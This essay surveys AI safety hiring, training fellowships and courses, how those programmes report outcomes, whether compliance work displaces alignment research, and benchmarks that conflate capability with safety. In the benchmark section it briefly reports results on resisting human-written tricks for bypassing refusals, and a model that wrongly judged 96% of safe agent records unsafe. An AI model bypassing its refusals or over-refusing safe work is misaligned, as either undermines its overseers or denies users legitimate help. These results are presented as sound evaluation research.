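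AI agents have made portfolios weaker evidence of ability, much as they weakened Andy Jones's PyTorch test. An agent could probably write most of the code for the cheating experiment, and a tidy report, in an afternoon. Employers now learn more from an applicant's choices than from working code, and an interviewer can ask about those choices, such as why the applicant distrusted the 12% and how they checked it. Someone who left the thinking to an agent will struggle to say which experiment should come next.

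Using AI does not by itself count against an applicant. Apollo Research, for example, expects its staff to use coding agents every day. Describing where an agent went wrong may even help an applicant, because employers need people who notice such mistakes.

### Why a trusted reference counts for more

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and ten of them are suitable, and that 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the others have a good portfolio to show. If the employer screens by portfolio, eight suitable people and 38 unsuitable ones pass, so only 17% of those who pass are suitable. Suppose the employer instead requires a reference from someone they trust, which 60% of the suitable applicants and 2% of the others have. Six suitable people and an average of 3.8 unsuitable ones then pass, so 61% are suitable.

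| Screen | Suitable people who pass | Unsuitable people who pass | Suitable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 8 | 38 | 17% |
| Trusted reference | 6 | 3.8 | 61% |
| Portfolio, if AI lets half of the unsuitable show a good one | 8 | 95 | 8% |
| Reference from generous referees, who also praise 20% of the unsuitable | 6 | 38 | 14% |
| Portfolio, then a work test | 7.2 | 3.8 | 65% |

References do better because there are 19 unsuitable applicants for every suitable one, so keeping out the unsuitable matters more than letting in every suitable person. But if referees also praised a fifth of the unsuitable applicants, as the professors in the MATS interviews might, a reference would be less useful than a portfolio.

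The trusted reference also misses four of the ten suitable people. An employer with one vacancy still has six to choose from, so it may not mind unless the best of the ten is among the four. Those four lose the chance at a job they could have done well, and may never learn why.

The last row of the table shows that an employer can do as well without references. All 46 people with a good portfolio take a work test, which 90% of the suitable people and 10% of the unsuitable people pass. The employer finds about seven of the ten suitable people, with slightly fewer unsuitable people among those who pass. But marking 46 tests at two hours each takes 92 hours, while calling a referee might take 20 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the test and the portfolio don't mislead the employer about the same people, which might be false if applicants can use the same AI agent for both.

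### The cost to outsiders

People from other fields are less likely to know anyone whose reference a safety employer would trust. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders of organisations and people who develop or match talent. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that mainly tested applicants' familiarity with the AI safety community, including whether they knew its vocabulary and which events and programmes they had attended. Three organisations struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field.

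One applicant with ten years' experience in product work was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Most of the 18 applicants in the study joined after an earlier article on the same subject, so they may be more dissatisfied than other applicants.

Hobbhahn thought in 2023 that hiring was mostly fair. When he learned who got a job he had wanted, he agreed they were a better fit. But he often already knew the person hired, so his experience is weak evidence of how fair hiring was to applicants whom nobody in the field knew.

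Employers can reply that a bad hire wastes the time of the few people able to supervise others. This is a good reason to look for strong evidence that an applicant can work independently, but attending the right events is not such evidence. Leaving a post empty also does harm, yet some employers prefer that to risking a bad hire. A reader who had worked in financial services commented that firms there largely accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts open.

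AI-written applications may give insiders a further advantage. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than five million cover letters on Freelancer.com from the months before and after the site introduced an AI tool for writing them. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation between a reply and the worker's reputation score, which is based on past work on the site, rose by 22%. Total hiring didn't noticeably change. Newcomers have little or no past work to be judged on. A safety employer that stops trusting letters may similarly rely more on people it already knows.

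Some employers try to limit the role of connections. Epoch AI hides parts of each application from reviewers where possible and marks its paid task anonymously. Organisations told MATS that it would help if mentors gave every departing fellow a structured assessment of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help only those outsiders who get a fellowship. More than 40% of fellows in earlier groups at Anthropic received a full-time offer there, but the company checks fellowship applicants' references at the first stage.

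## What courses, fellowships and certificates teach, and where graduates go

A fellowship can give an outsider the trusted reference that employers look for, because the fellow spends months on a project under an established mentor. Technical bootcamps are shorter and teach people to build and test models. Other courses and certificates cover the arguments about AI risk or the laws that apply to AI, and most people take them while working.

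### A bootcamp week by week

Redwood Research's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which drew 500 applications for 30 places, first ran in Berkeley in early 2022. Over three weeks, participants wrote their own versions of standard parts of PyTorch and built language models from scratch. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), in London, adapted much of this material. In 2023 ARENA lasted six weeks and covered training at scale, which means spreading one training run over many machines. The 2026 timetable has a week on evaluations but none on training at scale, although distributed systems were among the skills Andy Jones had hoped to find in engineers.

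The latest course, ARENA 8.0, ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. The optional first week covers PyTorch and backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each number in a network to reduce its errors. Participants also build a copy of GPT-2, an early language model.

The second week is on interpretability. Participants look for induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has already mentioned "Dr Okafor", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Dr". Participants also train linear probes, simple classifiers meant to detect information in a model's internal activity. The aim is to reproduce the results of important papers, but several people said they got only about halfway through the material.

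In the third week, participants write two standard algorithms for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They then use one to train a language model, with human preferences as the reward, much as OpenAI and DeepMind did for the simulated backflip. Newer exercises base the reward on something a program can check, such as whether a sum is right.

The fourth week is the closest to an evaluations engineer's job. Participants write a threat model, use a language model to generate test questions, run those questions with the AI Security Institute's Inspect program, and build an agent to test. In the last week, they do their own project and hear from employers about hiring.

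| Week | What a graduate can build | Confidence out of 10, before and after | Estimated time to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | Small neural networks, a copy of GPT-2 | PyTorch: 4.3, then 7.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Interpretability | A one-layer language model, probes that read its activity | Building the model: 6.6, then 9.2 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | Agents that learn from rewards, a model trained on preferences | Building one type of agent: 3.3, then 7.9 | 3.3 weeks |
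| Evaluations | A set of test questions, an agent that uses a language model | Building the agent: 4.5, then 8.3 | 1.3 weeks |

Participants reported all the numbers in the table themselves. Someone who has built an agent once, with a partner and a teaching assistant nearby, may be overconfident about doing it alone. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could give a similar one on the last day.

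The time estimates are guesses too, but they suggest that the taught weeks save a lot of time in reinforcement learning and little in evaluations. For interpretability, the average guess fell from 3.5 weeks to 2.4 over the last three courses, perhaps because AI tutors have made it easier to study alone or because the latest group had more academic experience. One participant said the main benefit was less speed than "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

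ARENA received 571 applications, up from about 370 for its January course. ARENA's report gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35. The higher number fits better, since 27 people started and eight could not attend. It implies that about 6% of applicants received offers. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were studying for one, and eight had come from AI safety work or another fellowship.

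Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 for the programme. A rough estimate of the cost per participant is just under £10,000 if the grant paid for three courses of 28 people, or nearly £15,000 if it paid for two.

When the summer course ended, six of its 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, all offered before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, and two of those openings came through their time at ARENA. Most of the remaining 14 were applying for jobs or planning to. In January, four of the 29 participants were being considered for jobs, one as a direct result of the course.

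ARENA could therefore truthfully advertise that 23% of the summer participants left with a safety job, even though it hadn't helped any of them get one. ARENA discloses the dates of the offers but still calls the results "an exceptional return". People take the course in order to start applying for jobs, so the last day is also too early to judge it. A survey a year later would be more useful.

### Fellowships under a mentor

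MATS took 120 fellows in summer 2026, with 100 mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. That autumn MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. Most fellows run experiments on models, but others work on theory, policy, computer security, biosecurity or founding new organisations.

MATS says applicants first write two long answers, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to run experiments then take one or two further tests, including three to five hours of coding. After that they apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Mentors rank the applicants they want, often after interviews and their own tests, and MATS matches these rankings with the applicants' preferences.

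MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

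MATS accepted 33% of applicants in 2022, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment defending the programme's standards. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application.

This selection process takes up rejected applicants' time too. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) counted 22 hours spent on an unsuccessful MATS application, 13 of them on forms for particular streams. If the 678 people who reached the mentors in summer 2026 but got no offer each spent 20 hours, they spent more than 13,000 hours in total, or over 100 hours for every place.

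MATS (2026) found that, in three cohorts, applicants' scores on its coding test helped to predict who would get in but had almost no relation to how highly mentors rated the fellows' work. Few people with low scores got in, which makes any relationship harder to detect, but MATS (2026) still recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

MATS's winter 2027 fellowship lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. Mentors guide the research, and a research manager supports each fellow. Fellows usually aim to write a paper. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that 31 of 33 fellows in one earlier cohort had published something since, compared with 12 of 87 in a recent cohort that had had only about six months to do so. According to MATS, more than 80% of fellows who apply for a 6-to-12-month extension get one, so a fellow can spend over a year in the programme.

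Constellation's Astra fellowship is longer and pays more. It lasts five months and offers help with finding a job or starting an organisation, according to *Astra Fellowship*. *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists alignment, evaluations and the oversight of very capable models among its topics. Pivotal's fellowship in London has run for nine weeks at a time and usually accepts about 3% of applicants. Fellows meet their mentor every week and separately meet a research manager, who helps them narrow their project and plan their career. They typically produce a paper or a policy brief. Tobias H, who writes for Pivotal, has announced that the next fellowship will start on 18 January and last 15 weeks.

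| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Computing budget | Reported destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work | 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month | Over 80% of the first cohort have full-time AI safety jobs |
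| Pivotal, nine-week version | 9 weeks | £6,000–8,000 in total, plus £2,000 for housing, and travel | At least £2,500 in total | 129 alumni, some at UK AISI and Google DeepMind |

For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, a total of $43,200 before housing, food, offices and staff. Counting the same items, Astra costs about $117,000 per fellow and the nine-week Pivotal fellowship between £8,500 and £10,500. Computing accounts for most of the difference, and the totals assume that fellows use their whole budget. The £10,000 to £15,000 for ARENA isn't directly comparable, because the grant presumably also paid for teachers and premises.

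The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is unpaid, but because it is part-time and remote, people who can't leave a job or move abroad can take part. SPAR offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026. Mentors choose their own participants. In autumn 2025, one project had 249 applicants and another had five. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects that autumn got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

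More applications help, but by less than a simple calculation implies. A 13% success rate among people who made one or two applications works out to a chance of roughly 9% for each. If the chances were independent, someone who made eight would succeed more than half the time. But mentors probably notice the same weaknesses in an applicant, and the applicant's eighth choice may be a worse fit than their first.

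Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* says its fellows have ranged from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years' experience. One fellowship can lead to another, which makes it harder to summarise where fellows go. Pivotal, for example, lists Anthropic's fellowship among its alumni's destinations. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that over 10% of fellows had later done another one. A second fellowship may be useful training, but counting it as an AI safety job makes the first look more successful.

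### Courses and certificates

BlueDot's courses on AI risk take much less time than a fellowship. The free course that employers told BlueDot they valued takes about 30 hours. Participants read about the risks and discuss them in small groups, but they don't get the practice they would need to run an experiment. In the 80,000 Hours survey of leaders, BlueDot's courses came first, the Talos Fellowship in European policy second, and MATS third. BlueDot may have come first partly because it is open to so many people, while a leader has little reason to recommend MATS to a stranger who probably won't get in.

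The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) is a certificate from IAPP for people who do compliance work like that of the supermarket's officer. IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* describes an exam of two and three-quarter hours with 100 questions, 15 of them unscored. In February 2026 IAPP expanded the part on AI law, which had focused on the EU's AI Act, to cover other governments' laws.

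| Subject | ARENA | AIGP |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works | Participants build and train models | Candidates learn what AI systems are and how organisations use them |
| Risk | Threat models, tests for dangerous abilities, control of untrustworthy models | Effects of AI on people, management of risk from design to use |
| Law | Not among the weekly subjects | The EU's AI Act, other AI laws, and how existing laws apply to AI |
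| Final task | A week-long project | A timed exam |

AIGP and ARENA would prepare someone to notice different problems with the supermarket's recruitment program. An AIGP holder should know that the EU treats such programs as high-risk and that the chain needs people to oversee its program. An ARENA graduate could write the software that compares scores for older and younger applicants, but might not notice that ten people over 60 are too few for a reliable test. Some participants in the summer course wanted clearer teaching on baselines and statistical significance.

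IAPP's evidence that its certificates raise pay comes from a survey of more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025. In *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, Kanthasamy and Jones found that median pay was generally higher for people with one IAPP certificate than for those with none, and higher again for those with several. They say the results don't necessarily prove cause and effect, but add that employees with more qualifications "tend to be more valuable to their organizations". IAPP sells both the certificates and training for the exams, so it benefits if readers conclude that certificates raise pay.

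Differences in where people work could alone produce such a gap. Suppose privacy staff earn $160,000 in the United States and $80,000 in Poland, with or without a certificate. If 80% of certificate holders and 50% of everyone else work in the United States, the holders will earn $144,000 on average and the others $120,000, a 20% difference that the certificate did not cause. Seniority could have the same effect if employers pay for their more experienced staff to take exams.

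The survey also covers all IAPP certificates, so it can't show what the AIGP alone is worth. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate, leaving fewer than 400 without one for comparison. The AIGP rarely appeared in the privacy job adverts that Yener and colleagues studied, so employers don't seem to ask for it much yet.

### Would graduates have found the jobs anyway?

Fellowships with very different lengths and budgets report similar results. MATS reports that 75% of its older alumni work in the field, and Astra reports over 80% for its first cohort. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) also cites claims of 90% from LASR Labs and 70% from Talos. Clay's rough estimate across nine fellowships was 80%. Good teaching may contribute to these results, but the fellowships also reject most applicants and choose people with the skill and motivation to find a safety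 job, so the percentages could be high even if the teaching achieved very little. BlueDot claims that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. A short course that admits many more people would have a lower percentage anyway, so this doesn't show that its teaching is worse.

Surveys can also miss the less successful graduates. MATS's 2024 alumni survey had a response rate of 46%. If 90% of those who replied to a survey with that response rate worked in the field, but only half of the others did, the true share would be 68%. In the MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose "probably", which is a much stronger answer than "possibly".

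A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 replies, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Its figures on employers are hard to use because they show 91% of one cohort at frontier AI companies and 100% of the same cohort at AI safety organisations. The answers on what had helped people are more informative. Better skills had 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The survey's written summary wrongly ranks connections and the CV above skills. But the CV, connections and references had 75 mentions between them, far more than skills, and a reference, for example, can help a fellow get a better job without making them a better researcher.

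Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, Astra, SPAR and BlueDot. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome. BlueDot didn't define "impactful role" or say how many graduates its 25% figure referred to. AI Safety Camp, which has far less money, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it.

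Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who only just got in with people who only just missed. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. Eighteen months later, 75% of those who scored 80 to 82 have safety jobs, compared with 60% of those who scored 77 to 79. The two groups were almost equally good when they applied, so the fellowship probably added about 15 percentage points. The other 60 points come from choosing capable applicants. The full method, regression discontinuity, also uses people further from the cut-off and measures how much the share with jobs jumps at the cut-off.

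MATS has much of the information it would need to compare the careers of people who got offers with those of people on its waiting list. In three cohorts, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, so the order of applicants near the cut-off is probably largely luck. In summer 2026, 126 people got offers and 63 were put on the waiting list, and MATS could check both groups' careers from public profiles. But with groups of that size, chance alone could move the difference between them by about 14 points either way, so a real benefit of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programmes.

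Some rejected applicants will train elsewhere, as yeedrag did when turned down by MATS and accepted by SPAR. A comparison with them would measure how much better MATS is than the next programme. That is useful to a funder choosing between the two, but it understates what training does for someone who would otherwise get none. It would also be little help in estimating the effect on the strongest fellows, who were never close to rejection. They may benefit most from a good mentor, or they may be the most likely to succeed without one.

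Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have got there without it. Kidd argued that the best applicants would take a job instead of joining MATS if they had a better offer. That shows they consider MATS their best option at the time, but they might have found a job three months later. Speed is a reasonable goal, and the same comparison could measure it by counting the months until each person's first safety job. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has investigated MATS's impact in detail, though it hasn't published the results.

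Thomas-Walters also emphasizes that 30% of MATS alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that committed might well have entered the field anyway. But the answer is better evidence about whether alumni needed the stipend than about whether they needed the fellowship, because someone willing to work unpaid may still need a mentor and a computing budget.

IAPP could make a near-miss comparison quite easily, because an exam score decides who gets the certificate. People who pass by one mark have learned about as much as people who fail by one mark. If the pay of those who passed then rose faster, the cause would probably be the certificate rather than their knowledge of AI law. But people who fail can retake the exam, so some of them would soon have the certificate too.

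None of these comparisons would show whether the field gains a worker. If a fellow gets a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had, the fellowship has changed only who does the work. This may happen often in junior research. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while the 80,000 Hours job board has carried about 1,400 postings a year across all kinds of AI safety and security work. Employers know more than fellowships do about whom they would otherwise have hired. For 15 placements by its headhunters, 80,000 Hours noted that the employers had hired someone they "weren't otherwise exploring". A fellowship could get similar evidence by asking each employer that hires one of its alumni who the second choice was and how much worse that person would have been.

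## Whether compliance work displaces alignment research

A fellowship can add to alignment research only if somebody has the money to employ its graduates and the time to supervise them. One worry is that complying with the new AI laws will use up both. The testable claim is that more compliance work causes less alignment research than there would otherwise have been.

Displacement is hard to test because nobody can observe how many alignment researchers a company would have employed without the new laws. Suppose a company employs 40 alignment researchers and ten compliance staff, and two years later it employs 60 of each. Alignment's share of the two groups has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number of researchers has grown by half. Compliance may still have displaced some research if the company would have employed 80 researchers without the laws, but it displaced none if the company would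 have stopped at 60 anyway. Even a fall in the number of researchers wouldn't prove displacement, because the company might have cut research to pay for a new chatbot.

### Four ways it could happen

Compliance work could compete with research for money. A company with a fixed safety budget might pay for an audit by leaving two research posts empty. This is most likely when one manager pays for both. If the legal department pays for the audit, the money might otherwise have gone to hiring more lawyers rather than researchers.

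The two kinds of work could also compete for people, particularly evaluations engineers, whose results go to both researchers and regulators. A hypothetical team of six engineers, each working 46 weeks a year, has 276 engineer-weeks. If the company releases six models a year and two engineers each spend two weeks per release preparing results for regulators, that takes 24 engineer-weeks, about 9% of the team's time. But if the company hires a seventh engineer because of the law, the team gains 46 engineer-weeks and has 22 more for research than it had before the compliance work.

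Managers' attention is harder to measure. A head of safety who spends two weeks on an incident report may put off deciding which experiments get more computing power. The delay would not appear in any headcount, because the researchers keep their jobs and titles.

Finally, the meaning of "safety" could narrow. If managers start calling a model safe once it passes the tests in the company's published framework, researchers with questions outside it will struggle to get support. Citron and Waldman think something similar has happened in trust and safety.

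### How many people work on safety

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated the field's size in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time workers as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | about 600 |
| Non-technical | 100 | about 500 |
| Technical share | 75% | about 55% |

The technical share fell by 20 percentage points while the number of technical staff doubled. The model in the 2022 version of McAleese's analysis predicts 484 technical staff for 2025, and the new count is 604. If other work had been holding technical research back, the count would more likely have been below the prediction.

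The comparison is weak, though, because McAleese's list of organisations grew between the two estimates, so some of the increase comes from counting people who were already working in the field but had been missed. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100, and suggested that if the pattern continued, the current figure might be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that the method had also changed. He had previously assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, but now counted its current number of staff for every year since it began.

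Some of the growth must be real, because organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 243 of the 604 people, although some of these people presumably came from older organisations. The AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in evaluations, account for 100 of the 243. McAleese's technical category is therefore broader than alignment research, which may have grown more slowly than the total.

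The non-technical category is an even poorer measure of compliance. McAleese uses it for policy, governance and advocacy work at organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and Pause AI, a campaign group. Of the roughly 490 people in the detailed list, only 20 work at frontier AI companies, ten each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another 50 work at the European AI Office, which enforces rules on companies. The list does not include compliance officers at banks or supermarkets, so the figures cannot show whether such jobs grew at the expense of research.

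One organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appears to have switched from research to advocacy. McAleese lists it as a ten-person research group that closed in 2024, and again as a five-person advocacy group that began the same year. The switch reduced one kind of alignment research, but campaigning for new laws is different work from complying with existing ones.

The figure for each organisation is also partly a guess. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then settled on a number by intuition. He estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had 30 people, but a reader thought it had more than 40.

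In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) likened leading AI companies' investment in safety roles to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 staff. Olson called the result "a rough estimate", and Mentat says the column doesn't make clear how the staff were counted or what qualified as a safety role.

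According to Mentat, about 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI, while xAI has two or three. Zico Kolter gave the same figure for OpenAI, but McAleese counted only 15 people in technical safety there, plus the ten in governance. The counts differ mostly because the definitions of safety work differ. McAleese tried to count teams working full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that this could miss people who work on safety part of the time. Kolter's figure also included work such as guardrails and investigations.

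McAleese's 15 is close to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate of 16 AGI safety staff, reported in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), so McAleese's 15 and Olson's 200 could both be roughly right for different groups of people. But treating them as counts of the same group would imply that OpenAI's safety staff grew thirteenfold in a year, from 15 in 2025 to 200 in 2026. Replacing 15 with 200 in McAleese's list would raise the technical total for the whole field by almost a third.

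Olson's percentage is also a poor measure of whether compliance work displaces safety work, because the other 96.6% of staff must include far more people who build and sell products than people who write compliance reports. Mentat says that OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share would roughly halve without anyone moving to compliance. The growth in sales openings at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that commercial work is a more likely cause of a falling share than compliance.

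### What researchers publish

Publications give a longer record than headcounts. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences from their titles and abstracts. A paper counted as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The conferences almost tripled in size over those years, but that growth alone would have produced only about 100 safety papers in 2025.

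So both the share and the amount grew while compliance jobs were growing. This counts against the displacement claim, although research might have grown faster still without the new laws. Academics write many of these papers, and reporting requirements for companies give them little reason to stop their research. The classification also depends on abstracts, in which an author can describe ordinary research on model performance as safety research.

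Company publications are more relevant. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. When they credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors, this research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

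Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their interest in bias declined. Only about seven of the companies' 1,527 papers mentioned audits, model documentation or evaluation standards in the title or abstract. If compliance were steering company research, one would expect more papers on compliance officers' concerns, such as bias in recruitment and audit standards. Strauss and colleagues regard the companies' focus as a failure. They want more research on what happens after release, including in medicine and finance, and partly blame a preoccupation with existential risk for the lack of it, which is close to the opposite of claiming that compliance work displaces alignment research.

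Their data ends before California's SB 53 took effect, so it can't show how companies responded to that law. It also leaves out unpublished work. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because it had become more secretive, and people who prepare reports for regulators seldom turn them into papers.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) continued the record to the end of 2025, adding 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to classify each title as safety work or not, then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time. The share fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke had expected Anthropic to do better, given its reputation, but suggested that the fall might simply reflect its product teams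 becoming more vocal.

A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* offered another explanation, that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment site Finke had not searched. Leaving out those posts could make a growing safety programme look like a shrinking one. Suppose a company publishes 20 posts on its main site one year, 12 of them about safety. The next year it publishes 20 safety posts, ten of them on a separate site, and 15 product posts on the main site. Safety's share of the main site falls from 60% to 40%, even though the company published eight more safety posts than the year before. Finke agreed that a second version should include the missing posts.

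Another reader pointed out that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so no amount of searching would let an outsider calculate what fraction of work on those models concerns safety. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal of science unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share without taking resources from its safety team. Finke's method gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, so a company could move half its alignment researchers to compliance and, for a while, keep its share steady by publishing shorter pieces.

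### When better scores do not mean more safety research

Even if the number of safety papers doesn't fall, the research they report could change. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. A larger model trained for commercial reasons may also do better on several safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Its developer could then report the improvement to the public or a regulator without having done any new safety research.

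To see which benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge into one capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of test results that best captures the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

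The measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank the same on both lists except that the top two swap places. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A result near zero means capability is a poor predictor of the safety score. A negative result means more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

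| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written tricks for bypassing refusals | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
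| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and TruthfulQA correlated with general capability at least that strongly. Such a benchmark may still measure something that matters, since it is better for a model to repeat fewer falsehoods. But larger models will probably improve on it anyway, so safety researchers can do more good elsewhere.

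The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject being measured. Ren and colleagues tested calibration, which is whether a model that says it is 70% sure is right about 70% of the time. Among language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it improves when a model is right more often as well as when its confidence is better calibrated. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. A company that wanted to look good could therefore present its Brier score as evidence of honesty, even though the score is closely tied to accuracy.

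Ren and colleagues name three causes of safetywashing. Work by a well-known safety team gets labeled as safety by association, researchers describe their projects as safety to win grants, and companies want good publicity, especially when regulators are watching. The last cause would connect compliance to displacement, because if a rule requires evidence of safety and lets the company choose the test, the easiest evidence to produce is a score that was going to improve anyway. The paper measures the correlations but not how often companies do this or whether regulation makes it more common.

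The table also gives some reason to think the newest laws are less exposed than this suggests. The catastrophic risks that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover include help with biological weapons. On WMDP, more capable models do worse, so a company can't improve its result just by building a larger model. It has to remove the dangerous knowledge or add safeguards. It could still be dishonest in a different way, by reporting only the lower of two test scores.

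In a later paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges which were unsafe. A company could outscore five of the 21 models with usable results by using a program that always answers "unsafe", which would score 0.690 out of 1 on the benchmark's main measure.

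On R-Judge, the link with capability depended on which errors were counted. A measure that weighted safe and unsafe records equally correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues counted only whether models recognised safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16. The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it wrongly judged 96% of the safe records in R-Judge to be unsafe. An agent that tries a harmful task and fails gets a lower harm score on AgentHarm, so part of the small model's good result may come from incompetence.

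Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising safe records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 chat models for their main results, but they finished in 2024, so their exact percentages may not hold for current models.

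*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It cites evidence that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by more than would be expected from greater general ability alone. If so, safety research still provides a benefit that larger models alone do not, and a company that replaced this research with reporting would lose that benefit.

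The tests cover a narrow range of dangers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) tested only risks that researchers already knew about, while just two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result was a pass/fail rate, which counts a rude reply and a working recipe for a toxin the same unless the designers separate them.

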